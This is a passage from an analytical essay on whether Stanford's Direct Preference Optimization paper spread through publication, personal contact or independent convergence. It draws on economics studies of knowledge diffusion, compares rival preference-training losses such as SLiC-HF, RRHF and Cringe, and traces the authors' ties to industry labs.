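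| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the record | Product | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.46 |
| People | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| Convergence | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.46 |

DPO's outside origin counts heavily against the people route and leaves publication and convergence equally likely. If 0.1 seems too low for the people route, raising it to 0.3 gives that route 0.20 and the other two 0.40 each, and publication and convergence stay tied whatever figure is used.

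If publication and convergence seem equally likely, choosing between them takes evidence that is more likely under one than the other, such as a second group that had derived the loss independently. Suppose a search would find such a group half the time if convergence were true and a tenth of the time if publication were. Finding one would shift the odds to 5 to 1 in favour of convergence, while finding none would shift them to only 1.8 to 1 in favour of publication. The second shift is smaller partly because a search could easily miss such a group, since researchers rarely announce work they abandoned when someone else published first.

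The calculation also treats all developers alike, although a small team probably needed the paper more than Meta did. And it starts from equal odds, with no particular justification. Economists' studies of how ideas spread in other fields give some guidance on better starting odds.

### Patent libraries and the effect of documents alone

Publication can explain the uptake only if people can learn technical ideas from documents without having contact with the inventors. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, tested this with patents. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude competitors in return for disclosing how the invention works. Because exclusion and disclosure arrive together, a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

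In a summary for the Cato Institute, the three economists explain how they got around this. Before the internet, the public could consult US patents only at the patent office's headquarters in Washington and at a network of patent libraries, which grew between 1975 and 1997. A new library let more people read patents locally without changing exclusion rights.

After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20% relative to similar regions. Furman and colleagues found that inventors increasingly took up ideas from outside their region, and that the effect was strongest in technologies where patents are more informative. In the 2018 working-paper version, they also report that the increase disappeared after the internet arrived, as one would expect if access to the text had caused it.

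Of the studies considered here, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of publication, because a library brings documents to a town without bringing the inventors. DPO also resembles the cases where the effect was largest, since its paper contains the complete loss and a working implementation. The study is a reason to start out thinking that publication is somewhat more likely than people to have spread DPO.

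The library study provides less evidence about convergence. An increase of 8 to 20% implies that local inventors would have produced roughly 83 to 93 of every 100 patents without the library. Patent counts also can't show whether inventors would have reached a particular idea on their own. Furman and colleagues could compare towns that gained a library with similar places that did not, but the DPO paper became available to everyone with an internet connection on the same day, so no comparable group of developers lacked it.

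### Scientists who move

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, studied how knowledge spreads when scientists move. They followed 9,483 elite life scientists at US institutions, 2,894 of whom moved to another academic institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004. If written work spreads equally well without its author, a move should not change how often people near the old and new workplaces cite it.

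The economists counted citations only to articles and patents that predated the move, because a new job can't change the quality of work already in print. They paired each article with one from the same journal and year that had a similar citation history and was by a scientist who had not moved. They matched patents similarly, by dates and technical class. They compared how citations within 25 miles of each workplace changed after the move.

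| Citations counted | Pairs | Change near the old workplace | Change near the new workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles citing articles | 10,249 | +0.026 (not significant) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing articles | 2,435 | −0.026 | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Patents citing patents | 1,417 | −0.121 | +0.041 |

The changes are in citations per year for each article or patent, relative to its pair. They look small because most citations come from elsewhere. By the end of the period, movers' old articles had received more than twice as many citations near the new workplace as stayers' articles had in a randomly chosen location.

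Academics near a scientist's old workplace kept citing the scientist after the move, which suggests that they could use the ideas without the person. Patent citations, more than 80% of which came from firms, fell after the scientist left. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that many firms can absorb academic research only by talking with the researchers. If AI developers resemble those firms, they should have had difficulty absorbing a paper from Stanford without such conversations.

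The rise near the new workplace also counts against the view that publication is enough, because all the work in the sample was already public and people still used it more once its author worked nearby. The internet did not remove this advantage, which was 0.164 citations a year for articles from 1995 to 2003, against 0.046 for those from 1975 to 1994. Azoulay and colleagues warn that other changes over the period may explain the difference.

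The moves may not have caused some of these effects. Citations near the new workplace began to rise two years before the scientist arrived, perhaps because institutions recruit people whose ideas already interest them. The fall in patent citations to patents also seems to begin almost four years before the departure, though that early decline is small and imprecisely estimated. Local firms may have lost interest first, and the scientist may have left partly for that reason.

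For DPO, the most serious gap is that Azoulay and colleagues excluded scientists who left universities for industry, the kind of move that would matter most. Life science also depends more on equipment and manual skill than AI research does. A biologist who moves has to take an entire laboratory along, whereas the core of DPO is a short function that anyone can copy. Researchers at AI companies also often write papers and attend academic conferences, so their reading habits may be closer to those of the academics in the study than to those of the biomedical firms. If so, the study is less of a problem for the publication explanation.

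### The wartime collapse of scientific exchange

The First World War suddenly cut researchers off from much of their field, and the results are relevant to convergence. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split between scientists in the Allied countries, such as Britain, France and the United States, and those in the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. Allied scientists prolonged the split after the war with a boycott that ended in 1926.

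The economists measured how much access to journals had worsened by checking the date stamps that Harvard's librarians had put on new issues. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. The share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by 0.22, or about 85%.

Iaria and colleagues tested whether scientists knew the enemy's new work but refused to cite it. Citations to the enemy's prewar research, which everyone had been able to read, did not fall disproportionately, so ignorance of the new work is a better explanation than political hostility.

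They then measured how the separation affected research. American biochemists had relied on leading work from the opposing camp, while American biologists had relied on leading work from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, losing access to the top 1% of research hurt at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%.

After the two camps were separated, output fell and the titles of their papers became less alike, by half a standard deviation relative to the similarity among papers from the same country. This is evidence against the idea that researchers reliably find the same things independently. If they did, separating them would have done little to reduce output, and both camps would have gone on producing similar work.

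Other researchers could much more easily have arrived at DPO on their own, though. The wartime scientists went without years of new results across whole fields. If the Stanford group had kept DPO to itself, other researchers would still have had the published formulas behind it and would have lacked only the last step. A decline in the output of entire disciplines is weak evidence of how long a few lines of algebra would have stayed undiscovered.

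The war also can't separate the effect of publication from that of personal contact, because it interrupted both. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 and only seven between 1915 and 1918. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912 and none in 1920 or 1924. Losing conversations with German colleagues may have affected the biochemists as much as losing the journals did.

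### University origin and the attention of industry

Iaria and colleagues say that reading frontier research is now easy, and that the main difficulty is picking it out from the millions of papers published each year. People had to notice DPO before they could copy it, and its university origin may have made that harder. Michaël Bikard's *Made in Academia* examines whether inventors at firms neglect discoveries made at universities.

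If companies do tend to neglect university research, a typical university paper would be less likely to reach them, and the illustrative calculation's 0.6 chance of seeing this record if publication spreads methods would be too high. DPO's success would also be more impressive, and might owe something to an unusual advantage, such as its simplicity or contacts at companies. This neglect may be less of a concern in machine learning than in other fields, since company and university researchers present their work at the same conferences, including the one where DPO appeared.

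Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought that DPO had received less attention than it deserved. Around the beginning of January 2024, in his opening letter for an issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch (*AI Discovers New Antibiotics, OpenAI Revamps Safety, Researchers Define AGI*), he suspected that DPO would have made "a huge PR splash" if a large language-model company had published it. He also complained that media coverage favours the biggest companies.

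In the rest of the letter, Ng praised the paper. He wrote that he rarely felt like giving a paper's authors a standing ovation, but did after reading this one. He took DPO as proof that universities could still do leading research on language models with modest computing resources. He was "cautiously optimistic" that it would have a huge impact within a few years and noted that Mistral AI had already used it in Mixtral.

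Ng praises where the idea came from, but he does not say that Mistral AI or anyone else would have lacked the method without the paper. Others could have been about to think of it themselves. His letter could not have prompted the first adoptions, because Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral were already out. Ng is also an adjunct professor at Stanford and has written papers with one of DPO's authors, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the paper reached readers without ties to the group.

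Klyman and colleagues make a broader case for academic research in a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). They say in its published summary, without offering DPO as evidence, that academics invented nearly all the core technologies of AI. They add that no university can now build a system to match the best from industry, and that companies have more than 1,000 times as much computing power. DPO is consistent with this account, since testing it took far less computation than training a frontier model would have. But Klyman and colleagues are arguing for public investment in academic AI, and they do not examine how any one method spread.

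The later statement, Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), comes from four of the institute's leaders, including Christopher Manning, one of DPO's authors. They write that open research speeds up innovation and lets ideas build on one another, with examples such as shared datasets and the PyTorch library. They also criticize companies for publishing less, citing six-month embargoes on papers at Google DeepMind. As leaders of a university institute, they have an interest in this conclusion, but the public tools they mention are real and widely used.

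One claimed benefit of openness is less duplication. That benefit exists only where several groups would otherwise have done the same work, as believers in convergence say would have happened with DPO. If they are right, the Stanford paper may have saved other teams some months of effort, but only on something they would soon have had anyway.

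## The case that developers would have found an equivalent anyway

Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula at the centre of DPO, the exact solution of the RLHF objective, to four earlier works, the oldest from 2007, and call it straightforward to derive. People who think developers would have found an equivalent anyway can therefore argue that the field was one short step from DPO in early 2023. They can add that, before the DPO paper came out, researchers at Meta, Alibaba and Google had each published a way to learn from better and worse answers without reinforcement learning.

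### The formula before DPO

The oldest of the four works comes from robotics. In 2007, Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal described reward-weighted regression, in which a controller learns by copying its own past actions and gives exponentially more weight to those that earned more reward. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, developed the idea further at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to do reinforcement learning with nothing but supervised learning. They asked which policy (a rule for choosing actions) would improve most on the one that had gathered the data without moving too far from it. Their answer is

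$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mu(y\mid x)\,e^{A(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $y$ is the action, $\mu$ is the policy that gathered the data, and $A$ is the advantage, meaning the reward minus the reward expected in that situation. The expected reward depends only on $x$, so subtracting it does not change the solution once the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. DPO starts from this same solution.

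Peng and colleagues trained a network to imitate recorded actions, using the formula to weight each action in proportion to $e^{A/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, a few high-reward actions can get enormous weights, which can make training break down, so the group capped the weights.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved the result for language models in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, using essentially the same proof that the DPO paper later gave. The work was done partly during an internship at a research laboratory of the South Korean internet company Naver. In a footnote, they say that Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had briefly mentioned this optimum in 2019, without deriving it. Ziegler's paper was OpenAI's first on training language models from human preferences, so people at a frontier lab had written down the formula more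 than three years before DPO.

Other researchers were working with the same optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which the DPO paper does not cite, derives it by treating the original model as a prior belief and updating that belief on the assumption that the answers are good. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (February 2023), Go, Korbak and colleagues described RLHF as a way of approximating this optimum and tried measures of distance other than the KL divergence RLHF uses.

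All these researchers started from a known reward and looked for the best model under it. That is awkward with preference pairs, because a pair records which answer is better but doesn't score either one. To use weighted regression, a developer would first have to train a reward model to score the answers. The Stanford group's new step was to solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the Bradley–Terry model, which let them train on the pairs directly.

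According to the DPO paper's statement of contributions, Archit Sharma started a discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. Rafael Rafailov proposed using autoregressive reward models, which score an answer token by token as a language model does, and then derived the DPO loss. Weighted regression was public knowledge, and the idea of a language model that doubles as a reward model was close to what other groups were doing, so a second group could have combined them.

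The same history gives some reason to doubt that developers would have found an equivalent. Ziegler and colleagues' paper contained both the optimum and a reward model trained on human preferences, so a reader in 2019 already had the main ingredients of DPO in one place. Korbak, Go and their co-authors published several papers on the formula without deriving DPO. Someone who believes others would have found it can reply that few people cared about preference training until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Stanford group published DPO six months later, and others might have needed only a little longer.

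### Other ways to avoid reinforcement learning

Researchers at Meta had approached the problem without any of this mathematics. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, wanted to teach a model what not to write, using answers labelled good or bad. Good answers get ordinary SFT. For bad answers, the obvious method is to push down the probability of every token, but this can push up the probability of rare or low-quality ones. The Cringe loss instead compares each token of a bad answer with an alternative drawn from the model's own likeliest next tokens. If the model's raw scores are $s^-$ for the bad token and $s^+$ for the alternative, the loss is

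$$\log\big(1+e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)=-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-).$$

DPO applies the same curve to whole answers. Adolphs and colleagues released the code for Cringe with their paper in November 2022, but they chose not to address ranked answers, so Cringe was not yet a method for preference pairs.

RRHF came out in April 2023 from Alibaba and Tsinghua University. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, take several answers to a prompt, from any source, and order them by a reward $r_i$. They then compute $p_i$, the model's average log-probability per token for each answer, and minimize

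$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;-\;\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x).$$

The first term is above zero only when the model gives a worse answer a higher probability per token than a better one. The second is an SFT loss on the best answer. Yuan and colleagues say the method adds only 30 lines to SFT code, and they released their code. On Anthropic's dialogue data, human judges preferred RRHF to PPO in 27% of comparisons, preferred PPO in 25%, and called the rest a tie.

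The RRHF paper also notes that the trained model can serve as a reward model, because its probabilities rank answers. The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, makes nearly the same point. However, the RRHF remark appears in a revision from October 2023, so it does not establish who had the idea first.

Google's method, SLiC-HF, appeared in May 2023, the same month as DPO. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of it on the Reddit posts and human preferences that OpenAI had gathered for its summarization work, and the Stanford group used the same data. The direct version trains the model on the human preference pairs themselves. In the other, the SFT model writes eight summaries of each post, a separate 11-billion-parameter model ranks them, and training uses the resulting pairs.

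The ranking model rated the SFT model's summaries above human-written ones 45% of the time, compared with 83% for the direct version of SLiC-HF and 86% for the ranked version. However, the ranking model was also used to select the ranked version's training pairs. Human raters preferred a small SLiC-HF model to OpenAI's much larger PPO model in 66% of comparisons, but the SLiC-HF summaries were slightly longer, and the two models were about equal when their summaries were of similar length.

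The direct version, the one that resembles DPO, produced summaries that kept getting longer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the human preference data, which came from other models, caused this problem. They got the 83% by stopping at the checkpoint that did best according to the ranking model, and they recommended the direct version for quick experiments.

Meta's second method came seven months after DPO. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, extended Cringe to preference pairs by multiplying the old loss by a gate,

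$$g=\sigma\!\left(\frac{b-M}{\tau}\right),\qquad M=\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x).$$

The gate closes once the chosen answer is sufficiently more likely than the rejected one. $b$ sets how much more likely it must be, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the gate closes. Xu and colleagues cite DPO and compare their results with it, so Pairwise Cringe is not an independent discovery. But they attribute their interest in pairs to the popularity of RLHF at OpenAI and in Llama 2, and they might have made the same extension without DPO.

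| Method | First public | Institution | What the loss compares | Separate reward or ranking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cringe | November 2022 | Meta | Each bad token with a likely alternative | Only for further rounds |
| RRHF | April 2023 | Alibaba, Tsinghua University | Average log-probability per token of ranked answers | Yes, unless people rank the answers |
| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | Google | Log-probabilities of two answers | Not in the direct version |
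| DPO | May 2023 | Stanford University | Log-ratios of two answers to a reference model | No |
| Pairwise Cringe | December 2023 | Meta | As Cringe, with a gate that depends on both answers | Only for further rounds |

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, RRHF and PRO as concurrent with DPO. PRO ranks several answers at once. With only two, it reduces to a logistic loss on the difference in average log-probability, scaled by the difference in reward. That is close to DPO without a reference model, although "concurrent" doesn't establish that PRO's developers were unaware of DPO.

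### SLiC-HF and DPO side by side

SLiC-HF is the closest of the earlier methods to DPO, and the two losses are easy to compare. Write $m_\theta$ for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the model in training, and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the same gap under the reference model. Then, for one preference pair,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max(0,\;\delta-m_\theta)\;-\;\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x),$$

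$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

In SLiC-HF, $\delta$ is the lead the chosen answer should have over the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues set it to 1. The last term, an SFT loss on a target answer $y_s$ with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model near its starting point. DPO has no such term and relies on the reference model for this instead.

The table gives the ranking part of the SLiC-HF loss and the DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$ for two preference pairs. At the start of training, the chosen answer's log-probability under the SFT model is 8 points higher than the rejected answer's in the first pair and 8 points lower in the second. Both losses are shown at the start and after training has moved each gap 9 points towards the chosen answer.

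| SFT model favours | SLiC-HF at start | DPO at start | SLiC-HF after | DPO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Rejected answer | 9 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.34 |

SLiC-HF makes no update on the first pair, because the model already has it right, and applies a constant push on the second until the chosen answer leads by 1. DPO treats the two pairs alike because it measures only how far the model has moved from the reference. It therefore keeps widening the gap in pairs that were correct to begin with, and it can nearly stop training on a pair before the model gets it right. With $\beta=0.5$, the DPO loss on the second pair falls to 0.03 once the gap has moved by 7 points, when the model still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

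The practical differences between SLiC-HF and DPO are modest. DPO, unlike SLiC-HF, uses a second copy of the model, but developers can compute that copy's probabilities in advance. SLiC-HF also needs a target answer for its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term. The original DPO loss has no such term, though Meta later added one for Llama 3. A developer who wanted to train on preference pairs with little compute could have started from either loss.

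The theoretical difference is larger. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in the ideal case, but Zhao and colleagues offer no comparable result for SLiC-HF, whose margin and weight are simply settings to tune. SLiC-HF therefore does the same job as DPO without solving the same mathematical problem.

### Simultaneous discovery as evidence

Historians and sociologists of science have long treated near-simultaneous discoveries as evidence that an idea was "in the air". In the early 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries "multiples" and argued that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to a single researcher would also have been multiples if others had not seen the result in print and stopped their own work. Rivals to the Stanford group may have stopped for the same reason.

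Merton's argument depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same one. If any method that trains on preferences without reinforcement learning counts, at least three appeared within about two months in the spring of 2023 (RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO). Only DPO qualifies if the method must use the DPO loss. The broader standard makes convergence easy to find, because almost any popular problem attracts several solutions.

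The rival methods were also less independent than they look. Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba adapted their ranking loss from a 2022 summarization method by Yixin Liu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues at Google adapted their own earlier summarization method, which they say had a similar intent to Liu's. The two groups reached similar losses partly because they drew on the same published research. The Stanford group seems to have worked independently, since it started from weighted regression and its paper cites none of the rivals.

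Michaël Bikard used simultaneous discoveries to study whether firms neglect university research. He looks for "idea twins", papers by separate teams that report the same finding at about the same time. If one twin comes from a university and the other from a company, a difference in how inventors use them can't be due to the idea itself. SLiC-HF and DPO are the closest to such a pair here. They appeared in the same month, addressed the same problem and used some of the same data, but DPO, which came from a university, spread and Google's SLiC-HF did not. However, their loss functions differ, so DPO may have spread because it was better, and the comparison can't isolate the effect of where each method came from.

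Proof that a lab had used the DPO loss internally before May 2023 would be much stronger evidence of convergence than any of these rivals. The papers from the large companies don't suggest that this happened. Google's researchers presented a different loss, and Meta's credited DPO to Stanford in both the Pairwise Cringe paper and the account of Llama 3. A lab claiming an earlier version would need dated code or documents to be convincing, because the derivation is so short that people could easily believe they had already thought of it.

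### The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 coincidence

The later case from the Allen Institute and Hugging Face is better evidence that separate teams can make the same choice. According to Lambert in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, both teams took their chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion.

The usual way to build preference data had been to collect answers from many strong models and have another model judge them. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe an alternative based on what they call the delta learning hypothesis, that the difference in quality between the two answers in a preference pair matters more than how good the better one is. In one test, a model initially solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. SFT on answers from a slightly weaker model lowered its score to 70.3%, and SFT on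 answers from a much weaker one lowered it to 46.4%. DPO with the slightly weaker model's answers as chosen and the much weaker model's as rejected raised the original model's score to 81.5%.

Anyone who accepts this hypothesis can do without a judge, since a large model's answer will usually be better than a very small one's. Two teams that both want a wide gap and both use the Qwen 3 family would naturally pick a large model and a tiny one, so one shared insight could explain the whole match. Geng and Lambert also describe the match more cautiously than Lambert does in his textbook, saying that SmolLM 3 "converged to a similar preference data setup". The Olmo 3 team eventually combined these large-and-small-model pairs with others in which a judge picked the worst answer from a pool that included weak models.

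The case makes it only somewhat more plausible that developers would have converged on DPO. A team can test a choice of models in days, while deriving DPO required an idea that the people who had worked most closely with the formula had missed. The two teams were also working on a problem within preference training in 2025, when both could draw on years of published work on DPO.

### From an available method to one in use

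If developers needed only an equivalent, some should have adopted the earlier methods. RRHF was available with code in April 2023, and SLiC-HF came from one of the world's largest AI laboratories. Lambert says SLiC-HF failed to catch on because of "a combination of factors" and adds that the reasons research methods are adopted are always hard to disentangle.

SLiC-HF may have failed to become a standard method partly because Zhao and colleagues tested it only on summarization, with models from Google's older T5 family, when most open developers wanted chat assistants. Another possible reason is that their best version still needed a large ranking model. The first reason doesn't apply to RRHF, because Yuan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter chat models on dialogue data, yet RRHF did not become a standard method either.

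Rival methods such as SLiC-HF and RRHF may have been worse than DPO, in which case they were not really equivalents, or DPO may have drawn effort away from them. Developers spent several months in 2023 finding data and learning rates that made DPO work, and then had less reason to do the same for its rivals. Without the Stanford paper, they might have put that effort into one of the other methods.

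Xu and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much worse a developer would have done with an older method. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the same human preferences using several methods, then scored each version by how often its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, much as AlpacaEval does. In a second round of training, the model wrote new answers and a reward model labelled them for further training.

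| Training | Wins after one round (%) | Wins after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.7 | — |
| Cringe, with chosen answers as good and rejected as bad | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| PPO | 48.5 | — |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0 | 54.7 |

After one round of training, the original Cringe loss gave about two thirds of DPO's improvement over SFT. Meta's researchers had published that loss six months before DPO, so on this benchmark a developer without the Stanford paper could still have had most of the benefit without reinforcement learning. This is probably the best evidence that developers would have found an equivalent anyway, although it comes from one benchmark and one small model. It also does not show that anyone would have thought to use Cringe on preference pairs in early 2023.

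Meta's own choices give the convergence view less support. It still used PPO for Llama 2, released in July 2023, eight months after its own researchers had published Cringe and about two months after DPO came out. The timing is weak evidence about DPO, since Meta must have planned much of the work before the Stanford paper appeared, but it suggests that developing a simpler method in-house was not enough to get it into a flagship model. For Llama 3, Meta chose DPO even though its own researchers had reported better results with Pairwise Cringe.

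Llama 2 can also support convergence in a weaker sense, because without DPO, Meta could have kept using PPO, which takes more resources, or switched to Pairwise Cringe. The Stanford paper may have saved Meta computation and engineering time without giving it any ability it would otherwise have lacked.

The timing matters more for small developers. RRHF, a method of roughly the right kind, was public before DPO, but the DPO paper may still have given them a method that reliably produced good chat models sooner. Zephyr appeared five months after the DPO paper. If RRHF had needed the same amount of trial and error, a comparable open model might have appeared at about the time Zephyr did. If it had needed a year and a half, the DPO paper saved these developers about a year.

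### What the rivals owed to publication

The rival methods were all public too. Google's group trained open T5 models on preferences that OpenAI had released. Alibaba's group used Meta's Llama weights, Anthropic's dialogue data and a published summarization loss. If companies had kept this work private, each group would have had less to build on, and their methods might have come later or not at all. The rival methods are therefore much weaker evidence that the field could have found an equivalent without publication than that it could have done so without the direct preference optimization paper.

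Most of DPO's adopters would also have gained little if several developers had each found an equivalent and kept it secret. If Google, Meta and OpenAI had done so in 2023, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute would still have had to find the method for themselves.

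## How separate the authors were from the labs and the adopters

The Stanford group that developed DPO had ties to the labs. One of the six authors worked for Google at the time, two others had worked there earlier, and two of the six later took jobs at OpenAI and Google. But there is no record that any of them worked at Hugging Face, the Allen Institute, Mistral AI or Meta, the developers with the best-documented uses of DPO. Their closest link to an adopter is that three of them advised the Zephyr team.

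A lab that employs a researcher may have the researcher's method before anyone else, and may have supplied some of the ideas behind it. A lab that might hire the researcher later still has to notice the work, probably through a paper or a talk, and gets the unwritten knowledge when the researcher arrives. A researcher can also start advising a lab immediately, without a contract, but often the only record of their conversations is a line of thanks.

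### Company jobs before the paper

"Direct Preference Optimization" lists Stanford as the affiliation of all six authors and adds CZ Biohub for Stefano Ermon. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund CZ Biohub, a non-profit biomedical institute. Meta later adopted DPO, but Ermon's affiliation with a biomedical institute connects him only remotely to Meta's language-model teams.

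Chelsea Finn, one of the DPO paper's authors, was also a Google employee, though the paper's affiliations omit this. According to her CV, she was a research scientist at Google from 2018 to 2024, first at Google Brain and then at Google DeepMind, and also an assistant professor at Stanford from 2019. She had spent time at Google Brain as a doctoral student, according to Facebook Research's *Chelsea Finn*, a profile from her years at Berkeley. How she divided her time between Google and Stanford is unclear.

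Finn's work with Google was mainly on robots. An earlier version of her CV lists RT-1 and RT-2, two 2023 papers with dozens of co-authors on controlling robots with the kind of neural network that language models use. But this work overlapped with research on language models. RT-2 adapted models trained on web text and images, and Q-Transformer, also on the CV, estimates the value of a robot's action piece by piece, much like the token-by-token reward models that Rafailov proposed while working toward DPO. The resemblance may only reflect shared interests among reinforcement learning researchers, and it doesn't establish that any part of DPO came from Google.

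Archit Sharma had also been at Google. On an old personal page, he announced that he was about to join Google Brain as an AI resident, a post for people starting out in research. By November 2022, six months before DPO appeared, he was Finn's doctoral student and was discussing robots that learn without human intervention on a podcast by the AI company Imbue (Imbue's *Archit Sharma, Stanford* (2022)). His background in robotics fits the group's starting point, weighted regression, which came from the same field.

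Eric Mitchell had been a software engineering intern at Google and a research engineer at Samsung Research America, where he worked on the safe control of household robots, according to Knight-Hennessy Scholars' *Eric Mitchell*. Neither job description mentions preference training for language models, so the jobs are weak evidence that DPO relied on a lab's unpublished knowledge of RLHF.

It is less clear whether Rafael Rafailov, Ermon and Christopher Manning had industry ties before May 2023. The DPO paper lists no company affiliation for them, but it also lists none for Finn, who did have industry ties, so the absence doesn't rule them out.

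Finn also knew people at several labs. Her CV lists talks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2016 and 2018, at the Allen Institute in 2018 and 2022, and at Apple in 2022. She spoke about robots and, more generally, models that adapt to new tasks or conditions. The talks were too early for her to have passed on DPO, but they gave two frontier labs and one later adopter a contact in the group.

### Who paid for the research

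The acknowledgements in the DPO paper name no AI company. Mitchell had a Knight-Hennessy fellowship, which Stanford awards to graduate students. Finn and Manning were fellows of CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. Stanford's Accelerator for Learning and its Institute for Human-Centered AI supported the work through a seed-grant programme on generative AI in education. The US Office of Naval Research gave a grant, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models provided part of the computing.

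A company that sponsors research may see the results before they are public, but there is no sign that this happened with DPO. Still, the paper gives a source for only part of the computing and doesn't mention Finn's job at Google. Samsung, Intel and Microsoft had also supported her career with awards in 2020. The funding is better evidence about who commissioned DPO than about how it spread.

### Later jobs and the dates of adoption

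*Lab Members*, from Finn's IRIS Lab at Stanford, lists former members Mitchell at OpenAI, Sharma at Google DeepMind and Rafailov at Thinking Machines, but gives no start dates.

Other records narrow down the dates. The AI company Thinking Machines launched in 2025, so Rafailov can't have joined it until well after Meta released Llama 3. His Hugging Face profile, *Rafael Rafailov*, also lists the AI start-up SynthLabs among his organizations, with no role or date. Sharma started at Google DeepMind in September 2024, according to Stackforce's *Archit S*, a third-party copy of a career profile and a weak source. Mitchell was still in the final year of his doctorate when MIT announced a talk in which he would credit DPO with helping to produce Zephyr and Tülu. The notice has no date, but he was almost certainly still at Stanford when those models came out.

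Finn left Google in 2024 and co-founded Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Manning was still among the leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2025.

The table compares these moves with the dates on which developers are known to have used DPO.

| Developer | First known use | DPO author on staff by then | Other recorded contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | October 2023 | None recorded | Advice from Mitchell, Rafailov and Sharma |
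| Allen Institute for AI | November 2023 | None recorded | Earlier talks by Finn; a Zephyr co-author on the Tülu 2 team |
| Mistral AI | December 2023 | None recorded | An author of Mistral 7B helped with early Zephyr experiments |
| Meta | April 2024 | None recorded | None about DPO |
| Google | Not established | Finn until 2024, Sharma probably from September 2024 | Public debate about a Google DeepMind variant |
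| OpenAI | Fine-tuning documentation dated 2025 | Mitchell, start date unknown | Talks by Finn in 2016 and 2018 |

Hiring an inventor therefore doesn't appear to explain any of the four well-documented adoptions. IRIS Lab's list shows no other former member at those four organizations, though it gives no employer for a few people.

The first prominent DPO model came from Hugging Face, although Google already had Finn on its staff. Google's published method that spring was SLiC-HF. This is some evidence that DPO did not spread mainly through employment. If it had, DPO should have appeared first at Google, but Google may have used it without announcing it.

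Google's researchers knew the method before Sharma joined. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a theoretical critique of DPO and a variant, IPO, meant to reduce overfitting. A researcher could have written that critique from the Stanford paper alone. But Finn worked for Google, so any use of DPO there would be a poor test of what outsiders can learn from publication.

OpenAI is harder to assess. *‘preference learning’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists a section on DPO in OpenAI's fine-tuning documentation and dates it to 2025. The documentation covers a service for customers who adapt OpenAI's models, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI trains its own models with DPO. Mitchell may have contributed to the service if he arrived before the company began work on it, but he can't have been the reason for starting it if he arrived afterwards. Even a clear order of events would leave some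 doubt about his influence, because OpenAI's staff could have read the paper in May 2023 like everyone else.

Labs could also hire from this group fairly easily. Of the 14 former doctoral students on IRIS Lab's list, four went to Google or Google DeepMind and one to OpenAI. A lab that read the DPO paper and struggled with the method could try to recruit one of its authors, who were doctoral students close to finishing. Labs would not have this option if a method's inventors were unwilling to move or unable to get a visa. So DPO's spread is weaker evidence that methods from such people would spread, even though the known hires came too late to explain DPO's early uses.

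### Advice to Hugging Face and answers in public

The clearest record of personal contact is in the acknowledgements of the Zephyr paper. Tunstall and colleagues thank Mitchell, Rafailov and Sharma, DPO's three lead authors, for "sharing their insights on DPO". They don't say what the advice covered, when they received it or who contacted whom first.

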